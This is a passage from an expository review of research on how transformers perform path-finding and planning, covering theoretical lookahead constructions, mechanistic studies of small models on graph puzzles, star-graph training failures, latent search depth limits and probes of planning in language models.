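| 114, 45, 167, 45 | 91: 2 | 114: 1 | 91 |

The goal does not affect these scores. The search ends when it happens to reach room 91, and it could just as well have begun with room 90. All the searching takes place in the written trace, without any latent planning.

### Lookahead with more layers

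Additional layers let the model check whether an exit leads towards the goal before taking it. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every k of at least 3, some transformer with k layers has a lookahead of

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

The first layer copies the ends of each connection and the goal, and the second collects the rooms one step away. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that range by path merging, and the last layer checks which exits have the goal within range. The lookahead is one step to the exit plus the range beyond it.

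| Layers (k) | Range beyond each exit | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 16 | 17 |
| 8 | 32 | 33 |

If no unvisited exit passes the check, the model continues with ordinary depth-first search. Three layers are enough to choose room 45 in the seven-room tree, and six are enough for a goal six steps away in a 127-room tree. Ma and Sojoudi note that small transformers trained on path-finding have learned a related form of path merging.

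The formula is more limited than it looks. Its construction, like Merrill and Sabharwal's, lets tokens read later tokens. It also stores counts that grow quickly, so the proof doubles the precision it allows with each added layer. The N log N bound on representation size therefore holds only for a fixed k.

The model also may not find the shortest path, because the check only returns yes or no. If a room leads both to the goal and to a neighbour of the goal, both exits pass, and the model may take the detour. Even a stronger rule that always picks the exit closest to the goal can waste many moves when the goal is out of range. Ma and Sojoudi evaluate that rule by dividing the length of the shortest path by the number of moves the search makes. In the worst case, with a lookahead of L and n reachable nodes, where n is at least L + 2, this ratio is (L + 1)/(2n − L − 3). For 100 nodes, it is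 about 1.5% at a lookahead of 2 and 21% at a lookahead of 33.

### What training can find

In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to find paths in trees by writing out the steps. With one attention head, the model learns backward chaining from the goal to the root. To give the path from root to goal, the model writes the backward path first and then reverses it, which takes two heads, one to find the next node and one to switch direction at the root. Both methods also work on trees outside the training data. One layer is enough partly because the input already holds both ends of a connection in one vector, so the model does not need another layer to copy the preceding token.

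General directed graphs are harder because they can contain cycles and several routes to the same node. Ma and Sojoudi prove that their two-layer model can learn depth-first search on them, but only under restrictive conditions. They fix the first layer and the matrices that determine what the second layer's heads move, and train only the matrices that determine where those heads attend. The starting weights have a special form. All the training examples come from one small graph, with its nodes renumbered in every possible way. The curated traces follow each edge out of one node in turn, returning to that node after each. Under these conditions, training, which the proof treats as a continuous process, drives the error towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes.

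Ma and Sojoudi prove all their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so the mathematics is secure. But the theorem does not cover how a language model learns, with all its layers trained together on mixed text. Even in the simplified setting, the starting weights matter. If all the trainable entries start equal, the result depends on a technical convention about derivatives, and under one choice of convention the backtracking head never becomes active.

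In their experiments with 16-node graphs, the model took about 500 times as long to learn to get the last group of test cases right as all the others. In these cases, the current node had both an unvisited exit and a connection back to the node the search had come from. Both heads gave points to that earlier node, and for a long time during training it outscored the unvisited exit.

Training can also produce depth-first search without example traces. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores a hidden tree. It observes only the current node and whether that node is a junction, a dead end or the goal, and it receives a reward only at the goal. The paper proves that reinforcement learning leads to a randomised depth-first search, in which one head tracks the exits already tried and another detects failure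 and triggers backtracking.

Training on shallow trees first helps the agent learn to search. On trees one step deep, it learns to leave dead ends and avoid repeating itself. On trees two steps deep, it learns to leave a junction after trying every exit. It then succeeds on deeper trees as well. If the goal is more likely to be in some branches and later rewards count for less, the agent learns to search the likelier branches first. Two agents with the same architecture can therefore learn to search in different orders.

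## Small transformers trained to find paths

With a small model, a researcher can generate all the training data and examine every part of the result. Three teams trained small transformers on puzzles related to the room puzzle, worked out how the models solved them, and found three different algorithms. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that works backwards from the goal towards the start. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) reports that its model merges paths. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives each connection a set of coordinates and compares distances, which is unlike any textbook search algorithm.

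In all three studies, the prompt contained a start, a goal and a shuffled list of connections, and the model had to answer without writing a reasoning trace.

| Study | Layers | Width | Graphs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | 6 | 128 | Binary trees with 16 nodes | Whole path from the root to a leaf |
| Saparov and colleagues | 6 | 16 | One-way graphs without cycles, up to 41 nodes | Next node on a path |
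| Cohen and colleagues | 2 | 512 | Two-way graphs with 3 to 10 nodes | Whole shortest path |

### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues studied a model with 1.2 million weights and one attention head per layer. After training on 150,000 random trees, it wrote the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

As in Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction, the first layer copies the upper node of each connection into the vector of the lower node. It also copies the goal to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. In each later layer, a "deduction head" finds the connection that leads into the node reached so far and copies its upper node to the last token. If the goal is room 91, the second layer copies 45 and the third copies 114, the start, so the next move is 45. With six layers, the model can climb at most five levels.

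Probes support the account of the first layer. Their F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) for recovering the connection from the lower node's vector rose from 0.11 before that layer to 1.00 after it.

To test whether the model uses the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues applied causal scrubbing. This method replaces an activation with one from a different input that ought to be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. Their hypothesis was that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 levels above the goal. They took pairs of trees that shared this node but otherwise differed, swapped the head's output between them, and computed

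recovered performance = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (model loss − random loss)

The random loss is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. A result of 1 means the swap did not raise the loss, and for paths of up to five steps the result was close to 1. This is stronger evidence than finding that an ordinary patch changes the answer, because it also shows that little else in the head's output matters for the prediction.

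On longer paths, the hypothesis still described the first four layers but not the last two, and the swaps made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. The model uses two additional mechanisms on these paths.

One of these mechanisms climbs the tree from several nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting path segments at tokens the model no longer needs, such as commas, and later joins them to the segment that ends at the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of these tokens with contents from another tree, predictions did not change on paths of up to four steps and hardly changed at five, but changed considerably on longer ones. A model that mainly uses backward chaining can therefore also merge paths when it has too few layers to climb the whole path step by step.

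The other mechanism is a heuristic that favours exits leading to nodes with exits of their own. Heads in the last two layers add to the score of each connection's upper node and subtract from the score of its lower node, ignoring connections that leave the current node. As a result, dead ends lose points. This makes sense when the goal is several steps away, because the next node can't be a dead end. The heuristic would be useless at room 114, where both exits lead to rooms with two further exits. But in a 16-node tree, a long path leaves few nodes for side branches, so many wrong exits are dead ends.

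The model was trained on shuffled lists of connections, but the detailed analysis covers only prompts that list them from the leaves upwards. Preliminary checks of other orders suggested that the model uses similar mechanisms but stores intermediate results at different tokens.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

The graphs that Saparov and colleagues used can have several routes to the same node, and the model only has to name a correct next node. Its attention heads can read later tokens as well as earlier ones, unlike those in a language model. The team trained separate models on three kinds of graph to test how much the training data matters.

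The naive distribution places nodes in a line and draws random connections that all point to the right. This is easy to program, but most of the problems have a lookahead of only one or two, and lookaheads above six almost never occur. In the star distribution, chains of equal length radiate from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.

The balanced distribution is designed to make shortcuts fail. For a chosen lookahead L, the program draws a chain of L connections from the start to the goal and adds other branches at least as long, so the model can't reject a branch because it ends early. It also adds a chain that leads into the start, which would otherwise be the only node with no incoming connection, and then more nodes with random connections. All lookaheads up to 20 are equally common.

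After training on 883 million examples, the model trained on naive graphs did poorly at a lookahead of five, even though its training data included some problems with that lookahead. The model trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs and worse on naive ones. Only the model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. The same transformer architecture can learn either a general search or a rule that works only over short distances, depending on which problems are common in training.

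To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation for one input at a time:

1. Run the model and record its activations, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight of the last token to zero and then to a large value. Mark the weight as important if the score of the model's answer drops by more than a threshold.
3. Repeat this in the earlier layers, marking weights that affect the answer or an important weight in the last layer.
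4. Find out what each important weight depends on, by replacing nodes in the prompt with unused ones and erasing information about positions.
5. Starting from the first layer, link the operations whose inputs earlier operations can explain, and delete those with no route to the answer.

This produces a diagram of which tokens passed on information about which nodes. The team then checked whether the diagrams matched path merging. In that algorithm, the vector for each node holds a set of nodes that can be reached from it. Each layer finds a node at the edge of the set and adds the set held there. In an idealised version, the chain A → B → C → D takes three layers:

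| After layer | Set at A | Set at B | Set at C | Set at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | B, C | C, D | D |
| 2 | A, B, C | B, C, D | C, D | D |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | B, C, D | C, D | D |

In layer 2, A's set takes in B's set, which adds C. In layer 3, A's set takes in C's set, which adds D. The range can double with every layer after the first, so six layers could cover 32 steps, whereas climbing one level per layer would cover five. The sets can also hold the nodes that lead to a given node.

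Saparov and colleagues analysed 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead, from the naive and balanced distributions. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges from the first layer to the final prediction carried every node on the path. Path merging explained almost all inputs for the trained models. The same analysis did not find path merging in an untrained model with random weights, so the method doesn't detect it in just any transformer.

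However, the analysis discards important attention operations that do not fit the hypothesis. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some inputs. Causal scrubbing is stricter in this respect because it measures how much of the model's performance the hypothesis explains.

The model's version of the algorithm is also less efficient than the idealised one. A considerable share of its merges did not join the largest sets available in that layer. Training had not required them to, because six layers are more than enough for the graphs that fit in the prompt. This may explain why another model, trained on lookaheads of up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but no higher. Knowing which algorithm a model uses is therefore not enough to predict where it will fail.

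The team trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of models that mastered their training data fell almost to zero. Larger models did not solve this problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they improved faster at first, but a model's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed to find the full solution.

### Coordinates instead of steps

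Cohen and colleagues trained models with only two layers. If these models used the first layer for preparation and then climbed one level per layer, they could cover only one step, but the shortest paths in the data have up to ten nodes. The best model still reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs.

Its method resembles spectral graph theory, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix to place closely connected parts of a graph near each other. The relevant matrix here comes from the line graph, which has one node for each connection in the original graph and links two of these nodes if the connections share an endpoint. If A records the links in the line graph, D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links at each of its nodes, and I is the identity matrix, then

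normalised Laplacian = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

The eigenvector for the smallest non-zero eigenvalue gives each connection its first coordinate, and the eigenvectors that follow give further coordinates. If one treats the connections in the seven-room tree as two-way, the first coordinates are:

| Connection | First coordinate |
|---|---|
| 114–45 | 0.32 |
| 45–167 | 0.45 |
| 45–91 | 0.45 |
| 114–90 | −0.32 |
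| 90–49 | −0.45 |
| 90–9 | −0.45 |

To get from 114 to 91, one compares the connections at the current room with those at the goal. The goal's only connection is 45–91. The connection 114–45 is about 0.1 away from it and 114–90 is about 0.8 away, so the next room is 45. This calculation does not involve visiting rooms in sequence. At room 45, the first coordinate is the same for 167 and 91, so choosing between them requires further coordinates.

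In the trained models, the first layer produces a vector for each connection. The distances between these vectors closely matched the distances between the spectral coordinates, with a correlation of 0.92 in the model with four heads. In the second layer, some heads attend to connections at the current node and others to connections at the goal. Cohen and colleagues wrote the corresponding method as an ordinary program, Spectral Line Navigation, which found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases. For about 80% of graphs, the program needed only the first spectral coordinate.

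How the models learned also fits this account. They first learned paths along a single connection, then improved on all longer paths together. A model that learned to search one step further at a time would probably have learned these in order of length. Many of the remaining errors occurred where several routes were almost equally short.

A graph with ten nodes can have up to 45 connections, so the team also predicted that a model would need vectors with more than 45 entries to represent the Laplacian fully. Models with 64 or more entries per vector learned the task, and a model with 32 failed. The 32-entry model did learn when the graphs had at most 15 or 25 connections, but not when they had up to 35.

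This is good evidence that the coordinates are present, but weaker evidence that the model uses them to choose a route. Cohen and colleagues did not change the coordinates to see whether the route changed. The program and the model are both right more than 99% of the time, so their similar accuracy is little evidence that they make the same mistakes. Many other methods might also fail in a narrow model.

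This model's shallow architecture is an obvious reason it did not learn backward chaining. But the three studies also used different graphs, prompt formats and attention rules, and none varied these one at a time. The studies show that transformers can learn different algorithms for similar tasks, but they do not establish what determines which one a model learns.

### Why an easy graph was hard to learn

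All three teams' models learned their task. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) had reported a failure on a task that looks easier. A star graph has several branches of equal length that radiate from a centre, and the model must write the path from the centre to the end of one branch. Only the first move involves a choice, and chaining backward from the end of the branch finds the right one easily.

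Small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba (which has a different architecture) all fitted as many as 200,000 training graphs perfectly. But on new graphs with d branches, they were right about 1/d of the time, no better than picking a branch at random.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard way of training language models, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. Once the model is given the first node of a branch, it can find each later node from the previous one with a single lookup. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

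After the model has learned the lookup, only predicting the first node can still train it to search. A partly correct search procedure doesn't reduce the loss on that node. If the search takes l steps and each step could be any of c operations, the model has to find one combination among c^l. With ten possible operations and five steps, there are 100,000 combinations.

Their experiments support this explanation. When they supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models also learned the task when trained to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, so the architecture was not what prevented them from learning it.

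Other training objectives can avoid the problem. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models trained to predict several tokens ahead succeed on star graphs with two branches, while models trained the ordinary way remain at 50%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict its next internal state as well as the next token, and the model solves close to 100% of star graphs.

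The type of graph also matters. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* reports that even ordinary training begins to work on binary trees, because the path can branch again and the previous node doesn't determine the next one. The tree structure probably helped Brinkmann and colleagues' model. Each move down a tree leaves a shorter version of the same problem, so training on the whole path also teaches the shorter searches.

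*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) found that a model can learn small star graphs with ordinary next-token training even if the cheat remains available. Mixing branches of different lengths helps, as does naming a node partway along the branch as the goal in some training examples. Both changes add easier versions of the same search.

Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that the hard part is following connections, not choosing a branch. Before writing the path, the model had to pair the first node of every branch with its last node, which requires following the branches but not choosing between them. The model learned the whole task in only 4 of 80 training runs. The models could identify the first nodes and the last nodes, but usually did not learn which belonged together.

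### Discovering a strategy and executing it

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) separates two abilities that earlier experiments had mixed: discovering a strategy during training from final answers alone, and executing its steps in a forward pass once the model has learned them. A model may be able to execute a search on problems so long that it would never have discovered the search by training on them.

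Xu and colleagues' models output only the first node on the correct branch, so there are no later nodes that could reveal the answer. They train each model on a single branch length, m, so it cannot build up from shorter problems. They count m as the number of planning steps, and exclude m = 2, the depth of the seven-room puzzle, because the one-step shortcut solves problems of that length.

With k branches, random guessing succeeds 1/k of the time, so they convert accuracy into a skill score:

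skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model counts as reaching a given number of steps if it does clearly better than chance for at least one of five values of k, from 2 to 10. This standard is lenient, since a model can meet it at seven steps without reliably solving seven-step problems.

| Model | Training on star graphs | Steps reached |
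|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | From scratch, 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuning, 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuning, 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuning, 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuning, 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning, 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples in the prompt | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, three examples in the prompt | None | 7 |

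Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning, so it had to answer immediately. With three examples, its average skill was 0.82 at five steps, 0.63 at six, and no better than chance at eight.

The limit on search depth here seems to come from training. The smallest model failed at four steps even though it has eight layers, which are enough for a lookahead of 33 in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, so too few layers cannot explain its failure. Models with 16 or 32 layers also failed at four steps. Ma and Sojoudi, however, suggest that their formula helps to explain why trained transformers search only to a limited depth.

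The course of training suggests the same. Models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought them to chance level. They then either jumped to almost perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When the small transformer failed, it went on to memorise its training graphs. Results near the limit were also erratic. At five steps, GPT-4o succeeded with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four, while Qwen 3-32B succeeded only with four and five. A training process that sometimes misses the solution could produce this pattern, but a fixed limit on what the models can compute is unlikely to.

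Models could carry out longer searches than they could learn through direct training. The best models trained on five-step problems performed above chance on problems of up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance. On problems longer than those in training, many wrong answers named a node on the correct branch but too far from the centre. Qwen 2.5-7B made 95% of its errors this way. One would expect such errors from a search that starts at the goal and stops too early.

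Training the models to write out their steps removed the difficulty of discovering how to solve the problem. The language models learned 20-step problems in about 20 training updates when Xu and colleagues trained them to write the route back from the goal. They also trained the small transformer on written steps, then gradually deleted those steps from the training answers. On graphs with two branches, it learned to do six steps without writing them, twice as many as it had learned without this help. With three or more branches it still failed at four steps, so its capacity also limits what it can execute.

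This distinction explains most of the apparent conflict between the studies. Saparov and colleagues trained on a mixture of lookaheads, so their models could learn an operation from short problems and repeat it on longer ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on a single length. Their graphs with a path length of five have four nodes on each branch beyond the centre, the length at which the small model of Xu and colleagues also failed. Frydenlund provides the most direct comparison, since the same kind of small model failed when every star had nine nodes and learned when the sizes varied.

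Attention rules explain part of the remaining difference. Saparov and colleagues' main models could read the connections in any order, which a language model cannot do. Frydenlund's models also learned small stars of a fixed size if the prompt listed each branch's connections in order from the centre outwards, although connections from different branches could alternate.

In 2024, Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not solve search through standard training, and that writing out intermediate steps would not remove the difficulty on larger graphs. They allowed that much larger models might behave differently. The 20-step result has since exceeded this forecast for written search on star graphs. Latent search has improved slowly with scale, with GPT-4o managing only two more steps than a model with 1.6 million weights.

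### What carries over to language models

These studies don't establish which algorithm a language model uses. Xu and colleagues examined attention only in their small transformer. When it solved graphs with three or more branches, it paid more attention than usual to connections on the correct path, moving back from the goal through successive layers. For the larger models, they had only the answers. Errors that stop partway along the correct branch are consistent with a step-by-step climb but don't establish the mechanism. Brinkmann and colleagues also leave open whether language models use similar circuits. Their model had different tokens for the same node at the upper and lower ends of a connection, which makes lookups easier than in ordinary text.

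The findings about training data are more likely to carry over. Ordinary text contains both short and long chains of reasoning, so it has some of the mixture that helped small models. GPT-5.4 could look five steps ahead without any examples of the task, so its earlier training must have taught it something useful. But text is probably closer to the naive distribution than to the balanced one, with many problems that need one or two steps and few that need ten. A model trained on it may well combine a short search with heuristics, as the tree model does on long paths.

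Transformers may handle a graph stored in their weights differently from one given in the prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had transformers memorise the connections of one large star graph and then predict the first node on the way to a given endpoint. This worked for branches of up to ten steps and graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100% on branches whose full paths were not in the training data. The models had placed the first and last nodes of each branch close together, even when they learned only individual connections. This reduces a search of many steps to a comparison of distances, much as in the models of Cohen and colleagues.

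A limit measured on graphs given in a prompt may therefore not apply to facts a language model has memorised. The evidence so far comes from artificial graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe results as mixed when models reason in natural language tasks without writing out their steps.

Frydenlund also warns against treating graph search as a substitute for search in general. The node labels in these tasks have no meaning, whereas the content of a real problem might make it easier to tell which pieces belong together. Xu and colleagues chose star graphs because such graphs don't offer these clues.

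They argue that the limits they found strengthen the case for monitoring reasoning traces, since a model that can plan only a few steps latently has to write out longer plans. This argument is reasonable for the models and task they tested. But the GPT-5.4 version dates from March 2026, and they could not fine-tune it, so anyone whose monitor relies on a seven-step limit would need to measure the limit again for each new model.

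## Reading attention and activations in an unmodified model

Xu and colleagues had access only to the answers of the language models they tested. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its attention and activations as it runs, without changing the model. They have done this on room puzzles and on ordinary text.

### Graph puzzles in 2023

The first research on how language models handle room puzzles studied their behaviour. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, gave eight models descriptions of connected rooms, people or objects and asked them to plan routes. They adapted the tasks from human experiments that had used pictures or videos, so the prompts were unlikely to be in the training data. In one task, two routes lead from a lobby to chests holding 10 and 50 dollars, and the model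 has to choose which room to enter first. Follow-up prompts move the money, open a shortcut or block a door.

Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, generally fell as the paths became longer:

| Path length | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 2 steps | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 3 steps | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Up to the longest in the graph | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

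The models did worse on a tree with seven nodes than on a graph of parallel lines with twelve, so the size of the graph was not the main difficulty. Momennejad and colleagues suspected that the models did well when the prompt spelled out whole routes because they could retrieve a route and change one step. On denser graphs, models that could list the connected pairs correctly still went in loops or invented connections, which GPT-4 did in over 20% of its four-step plans. The team concluded that the models lacked a usable cognitive map, an internal representation of how the places connect.

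These models are long out of date, and GPT-5.4 can look five steps ahead on star graphs without writing anything down. But behaviour alone could not explain how the older models solved the easier tasks, so the team proposed analysing their attention and activations next.

### One search step per layer?

Ida Momennejad, who led that study, also worked on AlgEval, and its case study takes up the proposal. Eberle and colleagues examined the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights. The tree in their prompt has the same shape as the seven-room puzzle:

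```
          lobby
         /     \
        O       G
       / \     / \
      W   Q   V   M
```

The prompt describes the connections and asks whether someone can get from the lobby to W, and the model answers "yes" or "no" with a single token. Other versions ask about Q, V and M. The correct answer is always "yes", because the lobby leads to every room. A model could answer correctly by noticing that the room appears in the description, or by always saying "yes". Unlike the puzzle of finding a path from 114 to 91, this task doesn't require the model to choose between two exits.

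Eberle and colleagues assumed that each layer might carry out one step of a search, visiting one room or one pair of rooms. If so, the order in which pairs stand out across the layers should resemble the order in which a known algorithm visits them. To find this order, they computed the inner product of every pair of room names' activation vectors at each layer. The inner product measures similarity but also grows with the vectors' length. They counted the pair with the highest value as that layer's step.

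They then compared the resulting list with every order in which breadth-first or depth-first search could explore the tree. The model's steps had to appear in the right order but not in adjacent layers. Suppose that four successive layers gave the pairs Q–W, lobby–O, V–M and O–W. For two possible searches that end at W, the comparison would be:

| Search | Connections in order | Found in the same order | Share |
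|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | lobby–O, O–Q, O–W | lobby–O, O–W | 2 of 3 |
| Breadth-first | lobby–O, lobby–G, O–Q, O–W | lobby–O, O–W | 2 of 4 |

For the real model, the average share was 0.18 for breadth-first search and 0.24 for depth-first search. Neither is a good match, and random choices would do about as well. Seven rooms form 21 pairs, so 32 layers that each picked a pair at random would find, on average, the first 1.5 connections of a search in order. That is a quarter of the six connections in a full search.

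The activations also changed smoothly. From layer 4 onwards, the pattern of similarities between rooms scored above 0.95 for resemblance between one layer and the next, with no sudden changes that might mark separate steps. This is weak evidence against a stepwise search, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. A layer could find the next room and write it into one token's vector while leaving the overall pattern almost unchanged. Smooth change also makes the extraction less reliable, since the same pair probably ranks first in many consecutive layers, and a list with few distinct pairs cannot match a long search.

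### Attention to the correct path

The attention results are more positive. Eberle and colleagues measured how much the last token, from which the model produces its answer, attended to rooms on the path to the goal and to rooms on the wrong path. They converted the attention weights to log-odds and fitted a statistical model with a separate average for each layer. The log-odds were higher for rooms on the correct path (b = 0.33, standard error 0.07), which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.4. If a room on the wrong path received 2% of the attention, a comparable room on the correct path would receive about 2.8%.

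In the 8B model, the difference was significant in 14 of the 32 layers. Three layers, two of them at the very beginning, attended significantly more to the wrong path. Early and middle layers attended to linked pairs of rooms, attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and attention shifted to the correct response around layer 19.

The significance tests are weaker evidence about other puzzles than the small p-values suggest. The degrees of freedom are consistent with a sample of attention heads. 32 layers with 32 heads each and two paths give 2,048 measurements, and subtracting the 33 fitted terms leaves the reported 2,015. If so, the tests show that the preference tends to be shared across one model's heads on this tree, but not that it holds for other trees. The goal may also account for part of the preference, because it is on the correct path by definition and the question names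 it.

Eberle and colleagues tracked how the rooms' vectors changed by projecting them onto two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar vectors close together but can distort larger distances. The lobby gradually separated from the other rooms, and the goal W moved away from Q, its neighbour in the same branch. The team suggests that this separation of competing rooms could be a primitive, and leaves for later work whether particular attention heads or function vectors produce it.

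The 70B model showed similar patterns, with a clearer separation between the correct and incorrect paths, and did not match either search algorithm. Testing a larger model of the same family is a useful check, but this test used the same small tree and easy question.

### A learned policy or a parallel search

Eberle and colleagues interpret these results as signs of a "policy-dependent" algorithm rather than an exhaustive search. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action in each situation. A model that follows one would shift towards promising rooms because of what it learned in training, without listing the alternatives. The abstract of *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, a companion paper on the 8B model, goes further and says the results do not support the idea that the model relies on an accurate map of the rooms.

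The interpretation is plausible, but a search could produce the same attention pattern. Any method that finds the goal has to use information about the path to it, so we should expect extra attention to that path from both a policy and a search. Xu and colleagues' small transformer also attended more to the correct path, and its attention moved back from the goal layer by layer, as in backward chaining. Eberle and colleagues did not compare Llama with backward chaining, which would need only the connections O–W and lobby–O, in that order.

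The mismatch with breadth-first and depth-first search does not establish that the model uses a policy or a heuristic either. Both algorithms visit rooms one at a time, whereas path merging handles many rooms in the same layer. If the model merges paths, recording a single pair per layer would discard most of the computation, and the order of the recorded pairs would mean little.

The extraction could miss even a search that takes one step per layer. In Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model, the climb from the goal happens in the last token's vector, while this comparison uses the vectors of the room names. Running the same extraction on a model with a known search algorithm would show whether the extraction can detect one.

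It is also unclear whether the attention affected the answer, because Eberle and colleagues did not intervene on the model, for example by blocking attention to O to see whether the answer changed. Their results are evidence against Llama's layers running a textbook search one room at a time, but they are consistent with a policy, a parallel search or a check that the goal appears in the prompt. The results also apply only to the forward pass. In Phi-4's written reasoning, Lippl and colleagues did find a cluster of breadth-first steps.

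### Reading words before the model writes them

A model that plans a sentence in ordinary text should hold some information about words it has not yet written, even though there is no list of rooms to follow. Researchers have looked for this information with probes and related methods.

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much a single activation vector from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, reveals about the tokens after the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The vector at "in" has to help produce "New", so the question is whether it also contains "York". The team tried four methods:

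- A linear probe predicts the later token directly from the vector.
- Another linear probe predicts the last-layer activation one or more tokens later, and the model's own output matrix turns it into a token.
- A transplant puts the vector into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, to see whether "New York City" comes out.
- A learned transplant does the same with a prompt of ten trained vectors, optimised to bring out the information.

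The learned transplant worked best. It agreed with the model's own prediction of the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. It was most accurate on vectors from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the last layer. Accuracy rose from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident.

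In the transplants, however, the team also supplied the tokens in between. To test for "York", they supplied "New" and let the rest of GPT-J continue. The result shows that the vector carries useful context for later words, but not that it already contained the choice of "York". Pal and colleagues did not call the effect planning. They tested only GPT-J, looked no more than four tokens ahead, and used only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

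### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did use that word, for information about the response as a whole. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a maths solution
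- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option it would choose after explaining a multiple-choice question
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its stance on a factual claim would match the truth

The probes beat random baselines on four pairs of base and fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less accurately. The team compared model sizes for two properties, response length and the choice of animal, and larger models within each family gave better results on both. The probes also predicted response length much better than the models did when prompted to estimate it.

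Many of these properties depend on the prompt, which makes the results hard to interpret. A difficult maths problem needs more steps, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the number of steps even if the model has not planned any of them. Hard medical questions are also more likely to get wrong answers, so difficulty could help predict those too. The choice of animal is a better test because many animals would fit, although the opening sentence of the story may still favour some. A useful control would be to predict a model's responses from a different model's activations. If that worked equally well, the probe would probably be detecting features of the prompt rather than a plan.

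Dong and colleagues also tracked two of the properties through the response. The probes' accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, which they attribute to an initial overall plan followed by more local writing. But they reused the probes they had already trained, so the drop might instead mean that the model stores the same information differently in the middle of a response. They leave open whether the information influences what the model writes.

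*ParaScopes* (2025) defines a model as planning a paragraph if one can decode information about that paragraph from the model's activations before the model writes it. In small models, it finds such information equivalent to at least five tokens of future text.

### False first steps

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose an explanation for why plans seem to fade. A prompt written by a person differs from the text a model would write, so the model starts with an uncertain plan that relies on general expectations from training. The plan shifts and then settles as the model's own text accumulates. An early activation would therefore predict later tokens poorly even if the model had planned the whole response.

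In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B guessed the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. The team collected 69 sequences per model, each starting from a different height, and used regressions to predict later guesses from the activations. The share of variance explained, R², fell sharply for guesses further ahead. When the team fixed the distance at eight tokens, which reaches the third guess ahead, R² rose as the sequence went on, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

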